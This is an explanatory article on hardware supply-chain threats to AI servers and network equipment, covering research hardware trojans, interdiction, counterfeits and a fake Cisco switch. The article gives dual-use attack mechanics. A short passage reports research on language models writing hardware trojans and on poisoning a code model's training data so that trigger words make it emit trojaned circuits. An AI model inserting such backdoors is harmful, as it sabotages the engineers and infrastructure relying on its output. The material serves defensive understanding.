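# Hardware supply-chain tampering and implants in AI servers and network equipment

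## How an AI server is built and where it can be altered

Hardware supply-chain tampering means altering, swapping or faking a computer's parts before the computer reaches its buyer. In an AI data center, those parts include the processors that train and run models, the circuit boards under them, and the switches and optical links that join thousands of processors together. An attacker who controls one of these parts may be able to read data or disable machines, and perhaps interfere with the models. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security tools, describes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) a demonstration with the chip designer NVIDIA of how compromising the underlying infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security controls detecting it.

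A common definition of hardware supply-chain tampering comes from *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It states that adversaries may "manipulate hardware components in products prior to receipt by a final consumer" to compromise data or systems. The definition excludes a dealer who sells worn-out chips as new, because the dealer's purpose is to make money, though the buyer may be no safer. It also excludes changes to a server already running in the buyer's data center, because they happen after delivery. MITRE does include changes to firmware, the software stored in a device's own memory chips, which runs before or beneath the operating system.

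### The parts of one machine

NVIDIA's DGX B300, used here as an example, has eight GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. Each GPU has its own memory packed beside it. The motherboard, or main circuit board, carries the ordinary processors. The server also has power supplies, network cards that connect it to other servers, and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when it is switched off. The BMC and several other components keep their firmware in flash memory chips, which hold their contents without power.

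An AI server has firmware in many of its components. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries in its component list, including the BMC, the drives, the network cards, the power supplies and the GPUs. Broadcom, Intel, Delta, Micron and SK Hynix supply parts on that list. An attacker might try to replace the firmware in any of them, and the BMC offers a route to many of the others. NVIDIA's *Updating Firmware for Individual Motherboard Tray Components* describes how an administrator updates another component by sending its new firmware to the BMC's network address. Cryptographic signature checks should block a false update sent this way, if they work.

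### From design to repair

NVIDIA designs the GPU with help from other companies. Chip companies license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms and lay out the chip with commercial design software, so an employee, a block supplier or a toolmaker could in principle add extra logic. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an attack in which a supplier of circuit blocks or the foundry (the factory that makes the chips) alters the circuits that multiply and add numbers so that they wear out early. The chip is meant to pass the designer's tests after manufacture and start making errors later, while it is running a model.

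The next stage is fabrication, which NVIDIA leaves entirely to other companies. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung among the foundries that produce its wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are made. A foundry has the chip's whole layout, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) pointed out in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* that a back door can be added at this stage even if the design was secure. The circuits are much harder to alter once the chip is made. A focused ion beam can cut and rejoin a chip's wires, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building locks into AI chips, notes that the features on advanced chips are smaller than most common tools of this kind can resolve. This makes it impractical to rewire a GPU during shipping.

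Packaging joins the finished GPU to its memory, which NVIDIA buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. NVIDIA uses a packaging technique called CoWoS, in which the GPU and several stacks of memory chips sit side by side on a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. A packaging company could substitute one of the chips or add another, and nobody would see the change without X-raying the package or cutting it open. Packaging engineers call the wiring layer an interposer, but security researchers also use that word for a device that someone places on the connection between two components to read or change the signals.

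The circuit board has many connections worth tapping with an interposer in the security sense. One is PCIe, the standard link between a server's processors and its GPUs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes Attack, in which an adversary with physical access to a GPU extracts an entire neural network from unencrypted PCIe traffic. In principle, whoever makes the board could get the same access.

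Making a circuit board usually involves more than one company, since one firm may make the bare board and another solder the components to it. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) argues that two decades of outsourcing cut costs and left boards open to malicious alteration. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (Hoque, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists both leaked secrets and deliberate failures in the field among the possible results. A board maker could add a component, reroute a wire, or fit a flash chip that already holds altered firmware.

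Contract manufacturers then assemble the server. NVIDIA lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its final products. Their staff handle every part in the machine and often load its first firmware, so they could swap in a fake part or install the wrong code. The division of labor may be changing. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that NVIDIA could supply partners with fully assembled compute trays for its Vera Rubin platform, leaving the big contract manufacturers little design or integration work. Wistron replied that it was continuing to handle the work. Having fewer designs would make it easier to spot a tray that differs from the rest, but a change to the common design would reach more customers.

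Training large models generally takes more than one server, so an integrator mounts servers in racks and wires them together. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists the parts of a cluster of DGX B300 servers, including InfiniBand switches, which route traffic between servers, and optical transceivers, plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. In denser products, the whole rack works as one computer. By NVIDIA's specification, one DGX GB300 rack has 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, 90 network adapters and nine NVLink switches, which let the GPUs exchange data directly. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* also lists eight power shelves with six supply units each, and gives the full rack's power draw as up to 142 kilowatts.

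The switches deserve as much suspicion as the servers. An NVLink switch has its own BMC, and NVIDIA's manual for these switches lists separate firmware for the BMC, the BIOS (the code that starts the machine) and the programmable logic chips. An integrator could alter any of this firmware or fit a transceiver from an unapproved source. Even an honest integrator may build two racks of the same model differently. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, covers more than 50 subcomponents in its breakdown of the earlier GB200 rack and finds that the large cloud companies' customizations heavily change the supply chain for these parts. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, found that Supermicro's GB300 rack has power shelves that Supermicro designed and made itself.

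During shipping, carriers, customs officers and warehouse staff handle the finished equipment out of sight of both maker and buyer. They could add a part to a device, rewrite its firmware, or replace the whole device with a lookalike. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for neurotechnology that also covers ordinary electronics, warns that an attacker with brief physical access can overwrite firmware without leaving obvious physical evidence. Extra stops on some routes give more people access to the equipment. For example, the American license that NVIDIA received in February 2026 to sell H200 chips to certain Chinese customers requires the chips to pass through an inspection in the United States first.

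In *Supply Chain Security Talk* (2019), the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang compares the hardware supply chain to a software flaw called "time of check, time of use". A program checks a file, an attacker changes the file, and the program then uses it, relying on the earlier check. Similarly, hardware can leave the factory in perfect order and be altered before someone switches it on.

A server can still be altered after it is installed. Technicians plug in cables, replace failed power supplies and send broken boards away for repair, and each spare part arrives through its own supply chain. MITRE's definition of a supply-chain attack covers a spare that was tampered with before the buyer received it. A technician who alters the installed server is an insider attacker, and the seals on the original crate do not protect against that.

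### What a buyer can check

A buyer who wants to verify a program can compute its hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the file changes, and check the maker's signature on it. Hardware has no equivalent check. As bunnie observes, "hashing" a server would require taking it apart and inspecting every transistor and wire, and the server would probably not work afterwards. Buyers therefore fall back on comparison and on reports from the device itself.

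To check a chip or board by comparison, an inspector needs a golden sample, which is one the inspector believes to be untampered. The inspector photographs, X-rays or electrically measures the sample and the suspect unit and looks for differences. This method misses tampering if the sample came from the same altered production run, because the two will match. It can also raise a false alarm, since two untampered boards will differ if the manufacturer changed suppliers mid-year.

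Attestation is a device's cryptographically signed report of its identity and the software it is running. In a typical scheme, the maker puts a secret key into a chip at the factory. When the machine starts, the chip computes hashes of the firmware and signs them with the key, and the buyer's software compares the hashes with values published by the maker. This check should reveal changed firmware at once, but it may miss an extra component soldered to the board, because the report covers only what the chip can measure. The method also depends on the key staying secret, and *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* warns that temporary physical access may be enough to read out a device's unique keys. The review recommends combining attestation with tamper-evident packaging, supplier audits and devices that refuse unsigned firmware.

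### Four things that people confuse

News reports and sales material often use "hardware backdoor" for almost any of the following. They differ in what has been changed, and usually in who would make the effort to change it.

| Kind | What is different | Usual motive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | The circuits of a chip, changed during design, fabrication or packaging | Sabotage or espionage | The early-wearing arithmetic circuits in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, a research design |
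| Hardware implant | A physical part added to or substituted in a finished device | Espionage | Bugs that Soviet agents hid in IBM Selectric typewriters to capture the typists' keystrokes |
| Counterfeit part | The part's identity: it is a clone, a used part or a cheaper one with new markings | Profit | About 3,500 fake Cisco network components whose discovery the FBI reported in 2008 |
| Malicious firmware on genuine hardware | Only the stored code | Hidden access that survives reinstalling the operating system | Rakshasa, Jonathan Brossard's demonstration of a replacement BIOS that could fetch malware at startup |

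Of these, a buyer is most likely to encounter counterfeits. *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022), a set of slides on hardware threats, lists cheap fakes and parts recovered from electronic waste under "Most Likely" and says they are not a security issue as such, with exceptions when the fake is something like a BMC. A seller of fakes wants the part to work well enough that nobody complains. But the slides also argue that chip-forgery techniques lower the cost of making implants. They cite Huang's estimates that an implant connected by fine wires inside a chip package would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars, and one in a package barely larger than the chip itself in the middle hundreds of thousands.

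The line between an implant and malicious firmware is also blurred. Intelligence agencies use "implant" for software too, so the word in a leaked document does not prove that anyone added hardware. A physical implant may also exist only to feed altered firmware to a genuine processor, in which case the attack depends on the processor failing to check that firmware. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) find that errors in implementation and security architecture were the root causes of the cases researchers cite most often, and of most other board attacks. If they are right, a server that rejects unsigned firmware does more to protect a buyer from board attacks than better inspection equipment does. This check would not protect against a trojan inside the chip that performs it.

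### Interdiction and seeding

An attacker can get altered hardware into someone else's data center by interdiction, which means intercepting equipment in transit, altering it and sending it on, or by seeding, which means altering it at the factory. In a leaked document quoted by The Privacy Issue, the US National Security Agency describes staff diverting a target's shipment to a secret location, fitting implants and putting the repackaged goods back in the post. The best-known allegation of seeding is Bloomberg's disputed report about Supermicro motherboards.

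Interdiction targets a specific buyer, so the attacker knows where the machine is going and can tailor the change to it. Seeding normally affects everyone who buys from the batch, including buyers of no interest to the attacker, any of whom might open the case and find the change. Seeding can be more targeted when a cloud company orders boards in its own configuration, because factory workers then know whose boards they are.

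A seeded part tends to be easier to discover than an interdicted server but harder to trace to whoever altered it. A seeded part exists in many copies, so it has many chances to be found. Schneier relied on this in 2018 when he rejected the Supermicro story, writing in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in bulk, a photograph of one would have appeared already. After Bloomberg published a longer account, he wrote in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* that he seemed to have been wrong about the story. More copies still seem to make discovery more likely in general, though this cannot settle any particular case. An interdicted server may be one of a handful, and perhaps nobody will ever look inside. If somebody does, they can compare it with clean units of the same model, and the shipping records narrow the search to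 a few days and a few people. With a seeded part, the batch number may identify the factory, but the buyer still has to work out who in the chain of design and supply made the change, and whether their employer knew.

Interdiction's clearest advantage is secrecy. The people involved can all work for one agency, under one set of secrecy laws, with some help from a carrier or customs service. The number of people needed for seeding varies enormously with the method. Schneier estimates that thousands of people could each slip a back door into a product "acting alone", and an engineer who alters a circuit design might need no accomplice. Adding a visible part to a production line takes more people, because someone must buy the part, program the machine that places it and explain it to the inspectors who compare boards with the drawings. A government with authority over the factory could order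 all of them to keep quiet. In an interview with Krebs (2018), former NSA official Tony Sager raised the case of a state that dominates a technology and could in theory plant something inside it. A state without that position has to intercept the equipment in transit.

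## Hardware trojans in chip design and fabrication, from 2005

In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* that the American military was losing control over where its chips came from. The report found that most leading-edge foundries were outside the United States, with IBM and possibly Texas Instruments as the exceptions. The American share of world investment in leading-edge chipmaking had fallen from 35% to 20%. The Pentagon had little power as a customer to reverse this, since it bought only 1 or 2% of the world's chips, down from 7% in the 1970s.

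The Board feared that someone could add "Trojan horses" to military chips during foreign manufacture. It also described subtler sabotage, in which small changes to the manufacturing process or wire spacing drastically shorten a chip's life. It concluded that neither extensive electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably find a compromised chip. The Board saw less risk in ordinary commercial chips, as long as the seller did not know they were going into a weapon. A company that orders tens of thousands of AI processors can hardly stay anonymous to the seller.

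The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, worked on the problem in a program called TRUST. Defense Industry Daily dates its first contracts to late 2007. According to DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), the program had three one-year phases. In each successive phase, teams had to examine more transistors in less time, detect more of the altered chips and raise fewer false alarms.

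DARPA counted any change to a chip as a detection, whether or not it looked malicious. This made sense because nobody knew what a real trojan would look like. But this method, like any comparison with a golden sample, misses a trojan that was already in the original. DARPA's *IRIS* describes a successor program that covered reliability and counterfeit parts as well as malicious circuits.

### Trigger and payload

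Most trojans have two parts, a trigger and a payload. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the trigger as the part that determines when the malicious circuit becomes active, and the payload as the part that does the harm. A trigger might be a counter that runs out, a particular value in the data, or a sequence of instructions. The payload might leak a key, switch off memory protection, or stop the chip from working.

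An early example came from IBM researchers in 2007. Their trojan used a 16-bit counter as its trigger and leaked the secret key by disabling parts of an encryption circuit. It used 406 logic gates, the small circuits that perform single operations such as AND and OR. It could steal only one type of key, and stealing passwords would have required a different circuit.

A rare trigger is unlikely to go off during testing, but the attacker must later find a way to set it off in someone else's machine. A timer avoids this problem, but it may go off during a long test, and the attacker cannot choose which machines it affects. Some trojans have no trigger and weaken the chip from the day it leaves the factory.

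### Who could insert one

Palumbo and Salvador (2025), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, add mask suppliers to the block suppliers, employees, design tools and foundries already mentioned as possible sources of trojans. Masks are the stencils a foundry uses to print a chip's layers. These people and tools handle the chip in very different forms, which affects what they can do to it.

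A block supplier or an employee works with the design while it is still source code, so they can read what each part does. The designer's own software will then place and connect any extra circuits they add. Purchased blocks are hard to check because suppliers keep the code secret and, as DARPA notes, often leave "unused" functions in it. Design software is also hard to check because it contains millions of lines of code, changes constantly and may need to contact its maker over the internet to work. DARPA suggested running the same design through tools from different vendors and looking for significant differences.

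A foundry receives only the finished layout, a file of geometric shapes. An attacker there has to work out which shapes form the target circuit, and cannot enlarge the chip or move existing parts to make room. The attacker can still alter existing circuits or add new ones in the gaps. An attacker at a packaging company has even fewer options, because they can only swap or add whole chips.

### Why functional testing fails

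Chip makers test their products mainly for manufacturing defects. Software generates test patterns that exercise as many of the known gates as possible, and a machine compares the chip's outputs with the correct ones. A trojan's gates aren't on the list of known gates, so the software generates no patterns to exercise them. Design checks have the same weakness, because they confirm that the chip does everything in its specification but generally don't confirm that it does nothing else.

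Random testing does not help much either. Suppose one particular 64-bit value triggers a trojan. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so a tester who tries a billion random values every second would need about 585 years on average to hit the right one. Trying each value once, in order, would cut the average to about 292 years.

A million test machines working in parallel could do the random search in about five hours. But the attacker can double the trigger's length to 128 bits, which takes relatively few extra gates and raises the average search time for the same machines to about 10^16 years. The trigger might also need several values in the right order, or a particular state of the chip's memory. King, Tucek and colleagues estimated in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008) that a processor with modest on-chip memory has at least 2^655,872 possible states.

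Since testing beforehand is unreliable, some researchers try to detect the payload as it runs. Palumbo and Salvador put a small checker between a processor and its memory. It stores check bits for each instruction when a program is installed, and raises an alarm if the processor later fetches an instruction that does not match. The final design caught every attack in their tests without a false alarm. However, they imitated trojans by changing memory addresses at random, and they assumed that the foundry and the team that built the checker were honest. The checker also verifies only that the right instructions arrive, so it would probably miss a trojan that gives extra privileges to a program the attacker has installed normally.

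### The Illinois malicious processor, 2008

King and colleagues at the University of Illinois wanted a trojan that could support many attacks instead of one. They modified Leon3, an open-source processor with 1,787,958 gates, and ran it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. The processor ran a full Linux system.

Their smaller modification added 959 gates, or 0.05%. It monitors the data passing through the processor for a secret sequence of bytes. When the sequence appears, the processor stops blocking ordinary programs from accessing the operating system's memory, and such a program can then give itself administrator rights. The attacker must first get that program onto the machine.

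The larger modification added 1,341 gates, or 0.08%, and removes this requirement. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker sends the machine a network packet that it did not ask for. The operating system has to inspect the packet before discarding it, so its contents pass through the processor.
2. The trojan recognizes the packet and copies hidden code from it into a reserved corner of the processor's cache, the fast memory on the chip itself. The operating system cannot see this code.
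3. The hidden code watches the login program and makes it accept the attacker's password for any account.
4. After the attacker has logged in, the code removes itself.

The researchers checked whether the attack slowed the machine enough to be noticed. Breaking in and stealing the password file slowed their benchmark programs by 1.34%, compared with 1.32% when an intruder who already knew the real password stole the same file. Leaving the back door open all the time slowed them by 13%, which was much more conspicuous.

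Functional testing would miss this trojan because no ordinary test contains the secret bytes, and security software would miss it because the trojan works beneath all software. It is less clear that a foundry could insert it, since the team added 117 lines to the processor's source code, which a foundry does not have. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) objected in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* that a foundry might not find room for the extra gates and their connections in a finished layout, and that photographs of the chip's layers would easily reveal the added gates.

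### Changing the dopants, 2013

Becker and colleagues first presented a design in 2013 that avoided both difficulties without adding anything to the chip. A transistor works because its maker treats different areas of the silicon with different impurities, called dopants. Some dopants give an area mobile positive charges and others give it negative ones. If a foundry swaps the dopants in a few places, it can leave a transistor permanently on or off. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay as the designer drew them.

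They applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers as secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can break the encryption. The generator's last stage produces each number by encrypting a secret 128-bit counter with a secret 128-bit key. An attacker who knows neither value has one chance in 2^128 of guessing the result.

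The trojan fixes all 128 bits of the key and 96 bits of the counter at values the attacker chose. Only 32 bits still vary, so the attacker has to try at most 2^32 possibilities, about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Fixing each bit requires changes to four of the 32 transistors in the circuit that stores it, so an attacker can weaken the generator this way by altering about 900 transistors.

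The numbers still look random to anyone who does not know the fixed values, because good encryption hides the pattern in its input. They passed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistical test suite. Intel's design also tests itself whenever it is switched on. It runs a known input and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with the correct one. The attacker can get past this by simulating different fixed values until one produces the right checksum, which takes a few billion attempts. The self-test still catches real defects, so it would not arouse suspicion by never failing.

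Becker and colleagues argued that photographs of the chip would not show the dopant change, and that an inspector therefore could not establish a golden sample, a chip known to be free of trojans. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) weakened this claim. It reports that an inspector can detect dopant changes by stripping the chip layer by layer and imaging all of it with an electron microscope. It also points out that dopant trojans can use only existing circuits, which makes it hard to build a sophisticated trigger. The random number trojan has no trigger, and it escaped functional testing because the encryption disguised its effects, which would be hidden less well in most other circuits.

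### A2: a trigger made from a capacitor, 2016

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan looked for a trojan that a foundry could insert and an attacker could switch on at will. Counting events with ordinary digital logic takes hundreds of gates, so they used a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a few transistors instead. Together these take up about as much room as one gate.

The capacitor is attached to a wire that rarely changes between 0 and 1. Each change adds a little charge, raising the capacitor's voltage by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. Charge also leaks away constantly, so the voltage stays near zero if the wire changes only occasionally. If the wire changes rapidly, the voltage rises past a threshold and triggers the payload, which switches the processor from user mode, with restricted rights, to supervisor mode, with full control.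 When the rapid changes stop, the capacitor drains and the trigger resets.

The researchers chose a trigger wire that signals a division by zero. Normal programs rarely divide by zero, but an attacker can write one that does so hundreds of times in a row. In simulation, the trigger fired after 240 billionths of a second. A second version required rapid changes on two different wires, making accidental triggering even less likely. The processor had many suitable wires, since about 3% of them showed almost no activity during a benchmark program.

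The team then had the chip made using a 65-nanometer process. Designers usually fill 60 to 70% of a chip's area with working circuits and the rest with filler. This chip was 80% full, and the trojan still fitted. The attack worked on the finished chips, and a varied set of benchmark programs did not set it off. Functional tests miss the trojan because they do not switch the chosen wire fast enough for long enough. The usual simulations miss it because they treat wires as either 0 or 1 and ignore the charge building up. The researchers also expected it to be too small for power measurements to reveal.

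A2 still requires a physical addition to the chip, so an inspector could in principle find it by imaging the transistor layer and comparing it with the layout. The capacitor's leakage varies with temperature and between chips, so a badly tuned trojan might never trigger or might trigger by itself. The attacker must also be able to run a program on the machine, which is a real obstacle on a closed system but not on a cloud server, where customers run their own programs.

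Wang and colleagues have since shown that trojans in sensors can be triggered without running a program. Their analog trojans respond to physical signals such as sound or laser light, and can then make the sensor fail or report false readings. The trigger worked more than 95% of the time on average across 14 sensors. Data centers depend on sensors to manage cooling and power, so these trojans may matter to them even though the chips involved are much simpler than GPUs.

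### AI accelerators and language models

A trojan in an AI accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, can alter the model the chip runs. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues showed this in *Evil from Within* (2023), using a commercial Xilinx accelerator design that runs on an FPGA. Their trojan detects a particular traffic-sign model and replaces 30 of its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as they enter the chip. The altered model then misreads any sign that carries a secret mark. The stored model and the software are unchanged, so checking them does not reveal the attack. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

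The 30 parameters were 0.069% of the total, which implies a model with only about 43,000. Large language models have billions, and their developers change them often. A trojan that must recognize one exact model could be out of date before the chip reaches a data center. The 2026 design described earlier, in which adders and multipliers wear out early, avoids this problem because it damages arithmetic in general and the attacker doesn't need to know the model, but it gives the attacker much less control over the result.

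Language models could make trojans easier to write. In *Unleashing GHOST* (December 2024), Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues asked three models to add trojans to the source code of a memory block, an encryption circuit and a serial port. GPT-4 did best, producing a working trojan in about 89% of attempts. A machine-learning detector missed every one of these trojans that could be turned into a real circuit.

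The same group reported more encouraging results for defenders in *TrojanWhisper*, also from December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified every trojan in a similar set of small designs, without false alarms. When the researchers renamed variables and rearranged the code, Gemini still found every trojan, but GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 85.7%. The models were much better at locating the lines that formed the trigger than those that formed the payload.

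These models are two years old, and current ones are probably better at both tasks. It is less clear whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The test designs were tiny compared with a GPU, and a defender has to read the whole design, while an attacker needs to change only one part. But an attacker gains nothing if the designer's own model reads every bought-in block before use. None of this helps to find a change that a foundry makes to the layout, because that change doesn't alter the source code.

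Attackers can also insert trojans through language models that engineers use to write hardware code. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali et al., 2024) showed that an attacker who plants poisoned examples in a model's training data can make it produce compromised circuits when a request contains certain words. An engineer using the model would then insert the trojan unknowingly.

### Cases outside the laboratory

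Allegations of real trojans are few, and the evidence for them varies greatly. One concerns Israel's 2007 air strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear site. Syrian radar failed to give warning, and *IEEE Spectrum* reported the following year on speculation that someone had disabled it through a "kill switch" hidden in its chips. The claim rests on anonymous sources and conjecture, and nobody has produced a compromised chip.

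The ProASIC3 case has much better technical evidence. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods reported a back door in this FPGA, which its makers sold for military and industrial use. They measured the chip's electrical behavior while sending commands to its test port, and so recovered a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions. They said an attacker with the key could read or change a configuration that the chip was supposed to protect.

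Some news reports described this as a Chinese back door in an American military chip. The security researcher Robert Graham replied that the finding looked like a debugging feature, which many chips contain, and that nothing connected it with China. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any way to bypass the customer's security and said the functions were an internal facility for factory testing. There is strong evidence that hidden access existed, but only weak evidence that anyone intended it for spying and none that a foundry added it.

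A similar distinction applies to the VIA C3, an older PC processor. Palumbo and Salvador cite its "Rosenbridge" back door, which Christopher Domas demonstrated in 2018, as an example of a trojan in a commercial chip. A special instruction sequence gives access to supervisor mode. But VIA's documentation had already mentioned an alternate instruction set for testing and other special uses, without explaining how it worked, so Rosenbridge is better evidence of a dangerous design decision than of sabotage.

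The clearest case of a deliberate backdoor is in a contactless card chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. The chip is compatible with MIFARE Classic, a type of card widely used for hotel doors and public transport. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen, of the security company Quarkslab, found that the chip accepts a hidden key, which is the same on every card of that model. Anyone who knows this key can recover all the owner's keys within minutes. An older Fudan model had a different hidden key, which also worked on some old cards from NXP and Infineon.

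Others can repeat Teuwen's test with a card reader, so this evidence is stronger than that for any of the earlier examples. A universal key is also unlikely to get into a chip by accident, though its purpose is still unknown. The designers may have wanted it for testing, and its presence in cards from several companies suggests a shared or copied design more than a single act of sabotage. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* uses the card to argue that supply-chain attacks are not just theoretical. The card is a good example of hidden access built into hardware, but it does not show that an outsider altered another company's chip.

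Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foundry maliciously changed a customer's design. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there were no reports of hardware trojans in practice, and the cases since then involve features that most likely came from the chips' own designers. This is only moderate evidence that foundry trojans are rare, because few people look for them. According to figures cited by King and colleagues, reverse-engineering one chip takes a week and costs up to $250,000, and the process destroys the chip. A foundry would also risk its entire business if a customer found an alteration, and a spy who wants access to a server usually has easier options, such as changing its firmware.

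## Counterfeit, remarked and diverted equipment, from 2008

Investigators know far more about counterfeit hardware than about hardware trojans, because customs officers seize counterfeits, prosecutors take the sellers to court, and customers complain when the equipment breaks.

American defense contracting rules treat a part as counterfeit even if only its serial number or date code is false. Gray-market goods are genuine products sold outside the maker's authorized channels. The same brokers often sell both, so a buyer looking for a cheaper genuine part may get a counterfeit.

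### How counterfeits are made

Discarded circuit boards are the cheapest source of fake chips. The US Senate Armed Services Committee described the trade in southern China after an inquiry in 2011 and 2012. Workers heat old boards until the solder melts, pull off the chips, wash them and sand away the markings. They then coat the surface and print a new part number and date. A recycled chip may work, but it has already aged, and the heat or static electricity may have damaged it.

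Counterfeiters can also start with an unused chip of a lower grade. Chip makers test their products and charge more for those that run faster or tolerate a wider range of temperatures. If someone grinds off the grade marking and prints a higher one, the buyer gets a chip of the right design that isn't rated for the speed or temperatures its marking indicates. It may pass a quick bench test but fail in a hot server.

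Whole devices take more work to counterfeit. A counterfeiter can clone a circuit board by copying its layout, or modify an old genuine device to resemble a newer model. Many devices also contain a small memory or security chip that identifies them to other equipment, and the counterfeiter has to copy, rewrite or bypass it. An optical transceiver, for example, reports its maker and serial number to the switch it is plugged into. Cisco's *Beating Fraud During the Pandemic* describes transceivers that counterfeiters built from scratch, with an electronic code written into each one. Investigators in that case seized 8,000 labels and more than 80,000 product brochures, and the evidence suggested a plan to sell nearly 100,000 fakes.

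### The FBI's Cisco cases and the Senate inquiry

In 2008 the FBI reported about 3,500 fake Cisco components, found through investigations of dealers who sold Chinese-made copies. Some of the copies reached the American military. In its briefing, the FBI raised the possibility that such fakes could give an outsider access to secure systems. Cisco told *The New York Times* that it had examined counterfeit equipment and found no sign that it had been re-engineered to allow such access.

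By May 2010, the Justice Department had counted 30 convictions in a wider crackdown on fake network hardware, along with more than 700 seizures of equipment with an estimated retail value of over $143 million. One of the convicted sellers, Ehab Ashoor, had bought fake Cisco transceivers from a dealer in China and meant to supply them for a Marine Corps network in Iraq.

The Senate committee then looked at electronic parts across the defense supply chain. Its 2012 report found about 1,800 suspected counterfeiting cases in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. The committee traced over 100 of these cases back through the chain of dealers, and more than 70% led to China. At the committee's request, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, bought 16 parts through online trading platforms. None was legitimate, and four carried part numbers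 the auditors had made up.

### The Aksoy case

In a later case, the largest involving Cisco, Florida businessman Onur Aksoy ran at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. They imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong and took in over $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). The goods' retail value was hundreds of millions of dollars according to that release, but over $1 billion according to the earlier indictment announced by the U.S. Department of Justice (2022).

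Most of the devices began as older, cheaper models, some of them discarded. The counterfeiters in China added pirated Cisco software, new labels and factory-style boxes. They often also added components to bypass the software's checks for a valid license and genuine hardware.

Hospitals, schools and government agencies bought the counterfeit devices. Investigators found them in classified information systems and in systems supporting the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and the B-52 bomber. A Pentagon investigator mentioned flight simulators, so at least some were in training equipment rather than in aircraft. Many broke down, costing some customers tens of thousands of dollars. The U.S. Department of Justice does not report that any contained a back door.

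Aksoy's business continued even though customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022 and Cisco sent seven letters telling him to stop. He answered at least two of the letters by sending forged documents through his lawyer. Agents searched his warehouse in July 2021 and took 1,156 devices. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. He also agreed to pay Cisco $100 million.

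### Inside a fake Cisco switch

*The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020), a report by the hardware security team at the Finnish company F-Secure, is the most detailed public examination of a counterfeit network device. In the fall of 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on its Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches, and some of them stopped working as switches. The company learned that they were counterfeit only when it tried to get replacements from the vendor. It then asked F-Secure whether someone had used the counterfeits to break into its network.

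The team compared two of the fakes with a genuine switch from an authorized distributor. One fake's port numbers were bright white instead of gray, and slightly out of line. Neither fake had the holographic sticker that Cisco put on the genuine circuit board. These differences are easy to see side by side, but a customer with only the fake would probably miss them.

One switch, which the report calls Counterfeit A, still worked. It had a tiny extra circuit board on its underside, wired to a memory chip that holds software for the switch's security processor. This processor checks the signature on the code that starts the rest of the machine. Janushkevich reconstructed how the added board defeats the check:

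1. The security processor reads its software from the memory chip twice, once to verify it and once to run it.
2. The added board lets the genuine software through on the first reading. During the second, it replaces certain bytes as they pass along the wires.
3. The altered software still checks signatures, but in some cases it compares only two bytes. It therefore accepts startup code that the counterfeiters have changed.
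4. The startup code loads Cisco's genuine operating system and verifies it. It then alters the copy in the machine's working memory, so that the operating system's own test for genuine hardware always succeeds.

Two bytes have only 65,536 possible values, so someone making repeated small changes to a program can expect one version to pass after about that many attempts. The gap between the two readings is a "time of check, time of use" flaw, a kind of flaw that bunnie compares to the hardware supply chain as a whole. The genuine switch had the flaw too, and F-Secure found no earlier public report of it.

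The owner could not have discovered the alteration by checking the stored operating system, because the changes existed only in working memory. F-Secure found that the stored system's hash matched that of Cisco's official version. The upgrade exposed the fakes because it overwrote the modified startup code. The operating system then ran its hardware test without interference, and the test failed.

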